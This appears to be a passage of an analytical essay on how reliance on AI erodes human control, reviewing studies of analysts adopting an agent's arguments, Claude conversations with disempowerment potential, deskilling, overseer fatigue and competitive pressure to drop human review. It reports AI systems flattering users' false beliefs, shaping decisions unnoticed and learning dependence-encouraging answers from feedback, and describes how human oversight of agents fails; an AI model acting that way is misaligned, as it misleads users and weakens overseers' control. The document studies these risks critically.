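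The accuracy argument for deferring doesn't apply here, because neither option was the right one. The quality of the agent's options can't explain why the analysts followed it either, since the coin chose those options. The analysts may have trusted the agent because it was good at the rest of the work, or heard a good argument for one option and never looked for the argument for the other.

The trial doesn't show that participants would have accepted bad advice, because they never received any. Someone who defers when both options are sound loses no accuracy and avoids an argument. The researchers also made the agents' preferences stronger than usual so that their influence could be measured. An agent that set out both options evenly might have much less effect. The 86% also excludes the eleven people who declined to use the agent, who may have been the hardest to influence.

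Anthropic was testing its own agent, so a repeat of the trial by researchers with no stake in the company would be valuable. The result isn't obviously favorable to its product, which is some reason to take it seriously.

The analysts' explanations of their decisions are more worrying. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half of those who answered a later questionnaire considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Most remembered their decisions accurately, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who said it took the lead. Asking people is therefore a poor way to find out whether they still make their own decisions.

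*Studio Anthropic*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, fairly objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up your intellectual autonomy. A student who adopts her teacher's argument can hold it as firmly as if she had invented it. AI systems can be very persuasive, so many of the analysts may simply have been convinced. But similar analysts were convinced of the opposite when the coin landed the other way. Even if each had good reasons for her choice, the coin would still explain why she found them better than the reasons for the opposite choice.

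The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points in their main model, with a *p*-value of 0.069, so chance could plausibly explain a difference of this size. A simpler analysis that didn't adjust for participants' characteristics gave a *p*-value of 0.037. Both tests are one-tailed, which makes them more lenient than the usual two-tailed tests because they cover an effect in only one direction.

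One explanation is that at this stage the analysts could check their own results against a threshold set by the task, a 3–4% improvement in productivity. A clear standard agreed in advance may help people resist a recommendation. However, the analysts' results depended on the four earlier decisions, which the agent had also influenced. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the analysts' recommendations to expand or end the programme just from the options the agent had favoured in those decisions, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. They describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs confirming, but it suggests that an analyst can judge the final question independently and still reach a conclusion that the agent shaped earlier.

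The coin flips also made the influence look more harmless than it would be in ordinary use, because agents pushed different analysts in different directions and their preferences would roughly cancel out over many analysts. A single commercial model might lean the same way in every office that used it. If a hundred teams used it to evaluate farm programmes, their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

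Using the agent still seemed to help. Analysts who used it took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those who worked alone. Three of the 50 who used it made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who didn't. Those who chose to work alone had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the whole difference. But an employer who saw these figures would probably want everyone to use it.

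### What people ask for in ordinary use

In experiments, researchers arrange the advice people receive, but in ordinary use people choose what to ask, and some ask for a great deal. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Deference alone doesn't count, and neither does losing a skill unless she needs it to see the world accurately or live by her values. By this definition, a patient who always follows good medical advice because she wants to avoid a stroke isn't disempowered, though she may still have lost real authority.

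A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe on three measures. *Reality distortion* means the AI could give someone false beliefs. *Value judgment distortion* means the person leaves moral judgments to the AI, and *action distortion* means the AI largely takes over the person's value-laden decisions or actions.

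Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The other two were rarer but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

Reality distortion has more to do with the AI flattering users than with users deferring to the AI. It most often arose because the AI agreed with something the user already believed, such as a theory that colleagues and government agencies were spying on them. A benevolent AI with good judgment would presumably not do this, so these cases tell us less about the arrangement than the ones in which people handed over their decisions.

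Some people, for instance, asked the AI to write every message they sent to a romantic partner. It supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. They appeared to send its messages almost unchanged, then came back for the next one. A few later regretted sending messages that hadn't sounded like them.

The potential for disempowerment was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health. The share was below 1% in software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all use. Some users were asking the AI to manage their relationships, which makes these figures uncomfortable for anyone who shares Raz's view that people should choose their own friends. Sharma and colleagues think an AI risks disempowering people whenever it replaces their value judgments with its own, however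 good its intentions.

They also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as expressions of regret or actions based on false beliefs. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. A person whose values had gradually shifted towards the AI's might not regret the change.

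These measurements are rough. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but the scale had only four levels, so a rating that close can still confuse moderate with severe. The researchers also didn't record whether the advice was good, so the study can't distinguish a person who had found a reliable adviser from one who would have accepted anything.

Among users who left feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. This could mean that people want to defer, or that they enjoy hearing that they are right. People who leave feedback may also differ from other users. Developers often use such ratings to train their models, so an AI could learn to encourage dependence without anyone intending it. The researchers tested a model that scores possible answers during training. Its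 developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

In the feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. People may have come to trust AI more, or a different group of users may have started leaving feedback.

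People's stated preferences are more encouraging. In a survey of 610 people about AI authority, most preferred hybrid decisions, made by people and AI together. This is some evidence that people don't generally want to be ruled by machines, but it doesn't show who would have real authority over a hybrid decision. The analysts in Anthropic's trial worked with an AI agent in this way and had the final say on every choice, yet the agent's preferences still determined most of the analysis.

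## How reliance weakens the ability to take decisions back

A patient who defers to a good medical system can change her mind later only if someone, usually her doctor, can still make the decision without it. Suppose he first asks the diagnostic system about his hardest cases, and a few years later asks it about nearly all of them. His judgment gets worse because he practises less on his own, and he knows less about each patient because he no longer works through the records himself. Overruling the system is now riskier for him, which gives him a good reason to hand over more cases, and then he practises even less.

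*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that many acts of delegation can together erode a skill, even though each may be reasonable and even efficient.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of this loop in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by to take over if something went wrong.

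An operator who is out of practice overshoots and then overcorrects when moving a plant to a new setting, while an experienced one needs only a few smooth adjustments. He also can't tell whether strange readings come from the fault or from his own clumsiness. Yet he usually has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which is when he needs more skill than average.

An operator who relies on automation also loses track of the situation. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

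An operator who monitors the computer can't keep his attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making him keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that engineers install the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask him to check its decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than he can, and faster, he can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

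She also worried about the next generation. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, but their successors would never have run a plant by hand. The same could happen with AI. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling, describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. They also weren't significantly faster. A doctor who has lost a skill may regain it with practice, but one who never learned it would have to start from the beginning.

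### Overseeing agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise agents for long enough lose the abilities supervision requires. Laws and company policies often call for a human in the loop, but that human has to follow a long stream of plans, actions and results that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. Agents also keep asking for permission, and after enough requests people stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue.

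Developers often train AI systems on human approval, which didn't happen with the automated plants Bainbridge described. An alert reviewer might reject a vague plan, while a tired one approves it because it reads well. If developers count a tired reviewer's approval the same as an alert one's, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer less careful.

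Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop, and they base their argument on other people's studies rather than a new experiment. They also note that developers increasingly train models on ratings by other AIs. That would reduce the harm done by tired reviewers, but it would also remove one way alert reviewers can correct a system.

Even experts take shortcuts when they oversee AI. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' company, Microsoft. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

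*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows what that shortcut can miss. The researchers gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the visible checks on two, and passed them on the other two despite a hidden defect. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions. One of the defective programs was supposed to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero.

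Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome, though in 65 cases they did at least one check beyond the required one. The extra check was often the wrong one, such as asking the agent to review its own code. In five cases they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how they had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, but their average confidence on those tasks barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of cases.

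Skill in the underlying work seemed to help. Beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If that pattern holds up, people can't make up for a lost skill by getting better at supervising, because good supervision consists largely of that same skill.

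### Evidence that skills decline

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

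The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

This comparison calls for caution because it wasn't randomised and a lot else changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many of these examinations as before. Hurried doctors might miss more adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as they would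 if the earlier rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

Other research is inconclusive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, mentions a prospective trial in which doctors' skills neither improved nor declined.

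Even if the decline was real, it may not have come from lack of practice, since the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to the AI became less motivated and less focused on days without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such a tool, as if waiting for it to point something out. A lapse in attention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a missed adenoma is just as harmful to the patient in either case.

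In the same study, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI on. A few months earlier, they had found them in 28.4% without it, though the difference could be chance. A hospital manager who looked only at the second period would conclude that AI raises detection by about three points, and might switch it on every day. If using AI makes people worse without it, then comparing their results with and without it will exaggerate how much the AI helps, which gives people a reason to use it more.

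Experiments can produce a similar decline in minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension with AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it. They then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. This looks more like a loss of effort than of ability, since people don't forget arithmetic that quickly.

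Longer studies are scarce. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed AI users through three surveys. The share who regarded AI as normal for regular work rose from 19% to 65%, and by the last survey 74% consulted it on difficult problems. The paper interprets falling confidence in some kinds of problem-solving as deskilling. But the surveys recorded how confident people felt, and Dissanayake's study of programmers shows that confidence can reveal little about ability.

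Some skills probably fade much faster than others. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted forgetting rates to published results and found that they differed about 25-fold, with pilots' manual skills fading slowly and students' exam knowledge quickly. The loop between reliance and skill loss could therefore take decades in one profession and a single school year in another.

### What it costs to take control back

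The accuracy a doctor loses by resuming control is *q − p*, where *q* is how often the system is right and *p* is how often he is right without it. The made-up figures below illustrate how this loss can grow.

| Stage | System right (*q*) | Doctor right (*p*) | Accuracy lost by resuming control |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| System improves, doctor keeps his skill | 99% | 75% | 24 points |
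| System improves, doctor loses skill | 99% | 65% | 34 points |

The loss from taking decisions back grows by 14 points, 4 because the system improved and 10 because the doctor lost skill. Practice could prevent the 10-point increase, but even a doctor who kept all their skill would lose 4 points more than before.

Suppose the system took over during an epidemic, as in the earlier example. If doctors take the decisions back after a month, they make 20 more mistakes per 100 patients than the system would have. If they wait until the stage shown in the table's last row, they make 34 more. A health minister would struggle to defend the first increase in public, and would probably find the second impossible to defend.

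Lost skill also matters when the system breaks. If a faulty update cuts its accuracy to 70%, doctors who are right 75% of the time should take over at once, but doctors who are right only 65% of the time should leave the faulty system in charge, because they would do worse. A large part of the reason for keeping people involved is that they can take over when the system fails, and as they lose skill, there are fewer failures in which taking over would help.

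### Remedies and their price

**Practice without AI.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that seemed laughable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) commented on the Polish study in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately.

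Practising on real patients lowers accuracy. If doctors decide 5% of cases alone and are 20 points less accurate on those cases, overall accuracy falls by 1 point, or 100 extra mistakes in 10,000 cases. If they are 34 points less accurate, it falls by 1.7 points. Starting early therefore causes fewer mistakes, though it still means asking some patients to accept worse decisions so that their doctor stays in practice. Practising on old cases with known outcomes would avoid this, but Bainbridge points out that unforeseen faults can't be simulated.

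Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The Polish centres were already doing something close to this for a clinical trial when detection fell, so either rotation alone isn't enough or the fall had some other cause. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, which could distinguish between these explanations.

An AI can deliberately make people do some of the thinking before it helps. The most encouraging evidence for this comes from a school experiment in which students practised maths with GPT-4. Those who could get answers from it freely scored 17% lower on later exams taken without it. Another group used a tutor version that gave hints instead. *The enrichment paradox* reports that the hints removed the harm entirely, while *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports that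 they removed only part of it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for more help when each request cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. People who were struggling may have asked more often, so the requests may not have caused all of the difference.

Friction takes time, and users tend not to like it. In Dissanayake's study, people who fixed a hidden defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Suppose careful checking always takes five extra minutes and catches every error. If the agent is wrong once in 20 tasks, catching each error takes 100 minutes of checking. If it is wrong once in 100, catching each error takes more than eight hours. Checking therefore becomes harder to justify as the AI improves, even for someone who does it perfectly.

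Employers could plant known mistakes in the AI's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this partly because it still works when the reviewer's judgment has faded. Bainbridge opposed artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting the computer. Reviewers would also need frequent reminders. When a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, Dissanayake's participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, although that group had only six people.

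**Stating one's own view first** did little to protect the analysts in Anthropic's trial, and its main value may be the record it leaves. A hospital could compare doctors' first opinions with what happened to their patients, and learn whether *p* was falling, while every patient still got the benefit of the AI's advice. Of the remedies here, this one therefore probably sacrifices the least. But doctors who know that their first opinions will change nothing may record them without thinking, like the operators who wrote down numbers without noticing them.

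### The comparison with calculators

People have lost skills before without losing control. Many adults are slow at long division, but they still control their calculators. Van de Sande and colleagues make this comparison themselves, arguing that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn to other parts. For example, doctors who no longer scan every frame for polyps might take more care to expose the whole bowel wall. In their view, this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or misleading. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* likewise contrasts the few signs of skill loss from AI with a large body of contrary research on earlier technologies.

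Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that AI is improving too quickly for people to adapt. A calculator differs too, because its user stays in charge by using other skills. Someone who can't do long division still chooses which numbers to enter and what to do with the answer, and she can check it on another calculator. A doctor who can no longer judge a treatment has lost the skill that let him overrule the system. He could ask a second AI, but if the two disagreed, he would have no good way to choose between them.

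Autopilot is a closer comparison, which van de Sande and colleagues also make. Pilots have kept control of their aircraft, but airlines pay for regular simulator training to ensure that they do. Even so, *The enrichment paradox* cites a study in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after prolonged use of autopilot.

The calculator argument is right that not everyone needs to keep every skill. The patient could never have chosen a blood thinner herself, so she relied on a doctor who could. A country might keep the ability to take back its medical decisions by having a few hundred doctors regularly work through old cases without AI, provided others listened to their warnings. But those doctors would not improve anyone's treatment while the AI worked well, and their salaries would become harder to defend with each year that passed without a failure.

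## How competition pushes people out of decisions

A hospital's managers can know that relying on AI weakens their doctors' skills and still let it happen. They may want doctors who can overrule the diagnostic system, and may have budgeted for regular practice without it. But if a competing hospital employs half as many doctors and sees patients a week sooner, patients and insurers will notice. The managers then have to weigh what their doctors' judgment adds to each decision against what it costs, and the expense becomes harder to justify as the AI improves.

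### What a human check has to be worth

Suppose an organisation pays *g* for a person to review each of the AI's decisions, and the review lowers the chance of an error by *d*. If an error costs the organisation *L*, a review saves it *dL* on average, so reviewing pays only if

*L > g/d*

A review that takes a clerk a few minutes might cost $2. If *d* is 1%, the organisation pays for 100 reviews to prevent one error, so reviewing is worthwhile when an error costs more than $200. If *d* is 0.01%, it pays for 10,000 reviews to prevent one error, so an error has to cost more than $20,000.

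As the AI improves, *d* falls even if the reviewer stays just as good. A reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors lowers the error rate by 2.5 percentage points when the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, but by only 0.5 points when it is wrong in 1%, so the threshold rises from $80 to $400. If she also gets out of practice and catches only a fifth of the errors, the threshold rises to $1,000.

Reviewers also overturn correct decisions, which can make *d* negative. Reviewers who overrode a highly accurate AI as often as Shaw and Nave's participants overrode their chatbot would do more harm than good. That kind of review would not be worth paying for, however large the penalty for errors, and a larger penalty would give the organisation more reason to get rid of it.

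The organisation also counts only its own losses. Suppose an error does a patient $50,000 of harm, but the hospital pays only $10,000 on average because many patients never find out. With *d* at 0.01%, a $2 review prevents an average of $5 of harm but saves the hospital only $1. The hospital therefore has a financial reason to drop a review that patients as a group would want.

### When a rival drops the check

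Competition can end human review even where review saves more than it costs. Suppose two lenders use AI to decide a million loan applications a year between them. Each application brings in $8 before subtracting the cost of review or of the errors review would prevent. Review costs $2 per application and lowers the chance of a $300 error by one percentage point, which saves $3 on average. A lender therefore earns $6 per application with review and $5 without it, so both should keep it.

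An applicant waits a day for a reviewed decision and a few seconds for an unreviewed one. If only one lender drops review, it attracts 70% of the applicants. The table gives yearly profits in millions of dollars, with the first lender's profit first.

| | Second lender keeps review | Second lender drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **First lender keeps review** | 3.0, 3.0 | 1.8, 3.5 |
| **First lender drops review** | 3.5, 1.8 | 2.5, 2.5 |

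Each lender earns more by dropping review, whatever its rival does. But if both drop it, neither is faster than the other, and each earns $2.5 million instead of the $3 million it would earn if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A lender with no rival would keep review if an error cost it more than $200. With this rival, an error must cost more than $440 for keeping review to be the better choice whatever the rival does. Dropping review first pays only if applicants care enough about speed that more than a fifth of the rival's applicants switch.

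Two lenders that compete for years might both keep their human reviewers, since each knows that if it drops them, the other can do the same. This is harder to sustain among 20 lenders, or when a new lender enters the market without ever having employed reviewers. A rule requiring every lender to keep reviewers would also work, if somebody could pass and enforce it.

States can face the same choice, with security at stake instead of profit. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect countries that rely on people for defence, regulation or economic planning to fall behind countries that give AI more power. A government that wants an officer to approve every use of force might still drop that requirement if it believed a hostile neighbour had already done so.

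### What waiting for people costs

The lenders' problem arises only if human review is slow enough to lose them customers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own staff, gives some idea of how slow people are compared with AI agents. It found that by August the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. The researchers identify human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so if the agents produced twice as much, reading it would take the whole week.

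BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents spent around 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for human input. If the work would have gone the same way without the waits, it could have finished in a fifth of the time. A company that believes this has a strong reason to let its agents continue without asking.

The figure probably exaggerates how much human decisions delay work, though. An agent that has finished its task is also waiting, and the person it is waiting for may be in a meeting or busy with another agent. Press accounts don't separate this idle time from pauses for approval. They also differ on what the 80% measures. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as the share of session delays caused by waiting for people, which would not show how long those delays were.

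Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, raises a more basic doubt in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), noting that the researchers never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost a company very little. But delay is expensive when a customer is waiting for the result and could go elsewhere, as the loan applicants could.

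The six-to-one ratio also needs careful reading, because an hour of an agent's time need not produce as much as an hour of a person's. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for employees. They added up agents' running time, including that of any helper agents, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes.

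Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes per engineer grew about fivefold and contracts per legal employee about threefold. More code isn't necessarily better code, and the employees who took up agents may already have had more ambitious projects. Competitors may still copy Anthropic without waiting for a better comparison.

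Employees responded by spending more time setting up, directing and monitoring agents, which the researchers call meta-work. Its share of interactive sessions grew from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This is a sensible way to handle more output than anyone can read, but an employee who watches a dashboard sees only the problems it was built to show. A Drexel University professor cited in the business magazine Inc. Russia warns that an AI may work reliably for months, long enough for employees to learn that checking rarely changes the result.

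Anthropic's employees tend to see the change as a promotion. Inc. Russia reports that strategic work has grown from a fifth of their time to 90%. Hiring managers also put more weight on autonomy and judgment than before. People may well be making larger decisions while agents make the small ones. But the analysts in Anthropic's earlier trial also thought they had made the important choices, when the agent's preference had determined most of them.

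Anthropic is an unusual company to generalise from, because it sells the agents it studied and its staff know them better than almost anyone. Two of the four researchers are Anthropic economists. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports the researchers' warning that other employers couldn't copy many of the company's practices.

Users outside the company also approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience. The share of sessions in which people let the agent act without any approvals rises with experience from about 20% to over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic study from February 2026. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which still leaves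 them some control if they pay attention.

In the same study, Anthropic concludes that overseeing agents will require new ways of monitoring them after release. It advises against laws that would make people approve every action, arguing that this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. The company would profit from fewer such laws, but its argument is consistent with what Mitchell and colleagues say about approval fatigue.

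Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that three-quarters of the companies using Claude handed it whole tasks. In finance, people began handing over decisions long before AI agents existed. Kulveit and colleagues say automated systems already make trading decisions, and think financial markets could become too fast for people to take part in.

### From single decisions to whole societies

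If lenders stop reviewing loans, people could still vote for stricter banking laws or take their business elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of influence would weaken too. They call any system, whether an AI or an economy, *aligned* to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think people keep an economy, a state and a culture roughly aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because these systems need them. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because people have had it in every society so far.

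A worker can buy a cup of coffee because she earns a wage and because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, people would earn much less in wages, what they wanted would have less effect on what companies produced, and strikes would lose their force.

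Companies would have reasons besides speed to replace people with AI. They can copy an AI system, which they can't do with an experienced employee. They also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, with few equivalents for AI. And once they expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train anyone for it.

Hiring at Anthropic fits that last prediction. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, junior employees made up 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 and 9% by mid-2026. The company still hired more technical staff in total, and Diario TI points out that the study doesn't prove AI caused the shift. But a company that hires fewer beginners today will have fewer experienced reviewers to choose from in ten years.

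Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may live better than ever on investments or government payments while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs. A benevolent AI would presumably prevent absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment is harder to rule out, because everyone involved could regard it as a success.

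Governments need their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that this need helped make states more inclusive. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. The same might happen to a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies.

Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, and rulers know it. AI forces that always obeyed would remove that limit on a government. Benevolent AI forces might refuse to commit an atrocity, but then the AI, rather than the citizens, would be keeping the government in check.

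Elections could continue through all of this. Politicians would still pass laws, but they might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a parliament would keep its formal authority while real authority passed to the AI advising it.

**Culture.** Kulveit and colleagues describe ideas and customs as competing for people to adopt them. Harmful ideas can spread, but those that ruined the communities that held them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to each other, a harmful idea could survive without human followers.

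Their early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm. The cultural part of the argument is the most speculative of the three, and Sydney is only weak evidence of a culture that no longer needs people, since it became famous because people found it fascinating.

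### Why one system may not rescue another

People might hope to use whichever of these systems still serves them to repair the others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such repairs can move the weakness somewhere else:

| Repair | New weakness |
|---|---|
| The state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income | People depend on the state, which no longer depends on their work or taxes |
| The state restricts harmful AI content | Officials gain power over what people read and believe |
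| Voters get more direct power over the state | Anyone who can shape voters' beliefs gains power over the state |

Those who gain from replacing people with AI can spend some of that money on keeping the practice legal. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence laws and public attitudes, and AI companies already have reasons to oppose some kinds of regulation. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may therefore also find it harder to win votes on how to respond.

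Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from what people want even while each AI system does what its users ask. This could happen to the two lenders even if each had an honest AI adviser devoted to its interests. Both advisers would recommend dropping review, and both would be right, because each lender earns more that way whatever the other decides. But if both lenders drop review, they end up with less money than if both had kept it.

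An AI that cared about both lenders and their applicants might do better by proposing that both lenders keep human review. But it could only propose this, and each lender would have to trust the other to comply. A lender choosing between AI advisers might also prefer one that put that lender's profits first. So even if developers could build an AI with good intentions towards everyone, buyers might choose a different one.

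*Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument about incentives and measures none of these effects. It suggests ways to track and protect human influence, but says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping that influence from declining.

### Opposition, liability and demand

People might resist much sooner than this argument suggests. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and similar scenarios by other researchers, for treating technology as the main cause of social change. He objects that in these scenarios feedback loops only make things worse, and societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies have organised movements and counter-movements, and people often push back when they feel someone is taking away their freedom.

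Jedlička adds that people act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, expecting very powerful AI could lead people into major conflict before anyone builds it. He calls such a break a *social singularity*.

Beliefs could affect what the lenders do too. If dropping review attracted 59% of applicants instead of 70%, each lender would do best by copying its rival. A forecast that everyone was about to abandon review could then come true because lenders believed it, and a credible promise to keep review could come true for the same reason.

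Jedlička is right that forecasts of steady decline leave out a lot of politics. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they focus more on why this would be difficult than on who might try. Still, opposition may not succeed. In one of Jedlička's own examples, armies went from muzzle-loading guns to weapons of mass destruction in about a century, and the success of the atomic bomb project created reinforcing feedback by bringing military science still more money.

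He also borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. The lenders decide freely at every step but have no way to decide together.

Law and custom can change the incentives. In its research on jobs, Anthropic expects legal constraints, the need for human oversight and other obstacles to slow the spread of AI, perhaps for years, according to City AM's *Anthropic*. In August 2026, Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* that AI did not yet systematically handle all the tasks of any job and that only one in five American companies used AI at all. Even at Anthropic, people still conduct sales calls and job interviews.

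Human judgment can also become more valuable as AI takes on more work. McCrory told reporters in January that Claude tended to struggle most with the most complex tasks people gave it, which made human direction more valuable on those tasks. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) concludes that people could be either a bottleneck or a "force multiplier". Anthropic also found, in about 400,000 coding sessions, that agents succeeded more often when the person directing them understood the problem. The threshold's *d* stays high wherever a knowledgeable person still prevents many errors, but it is unclear how long such areas will last.

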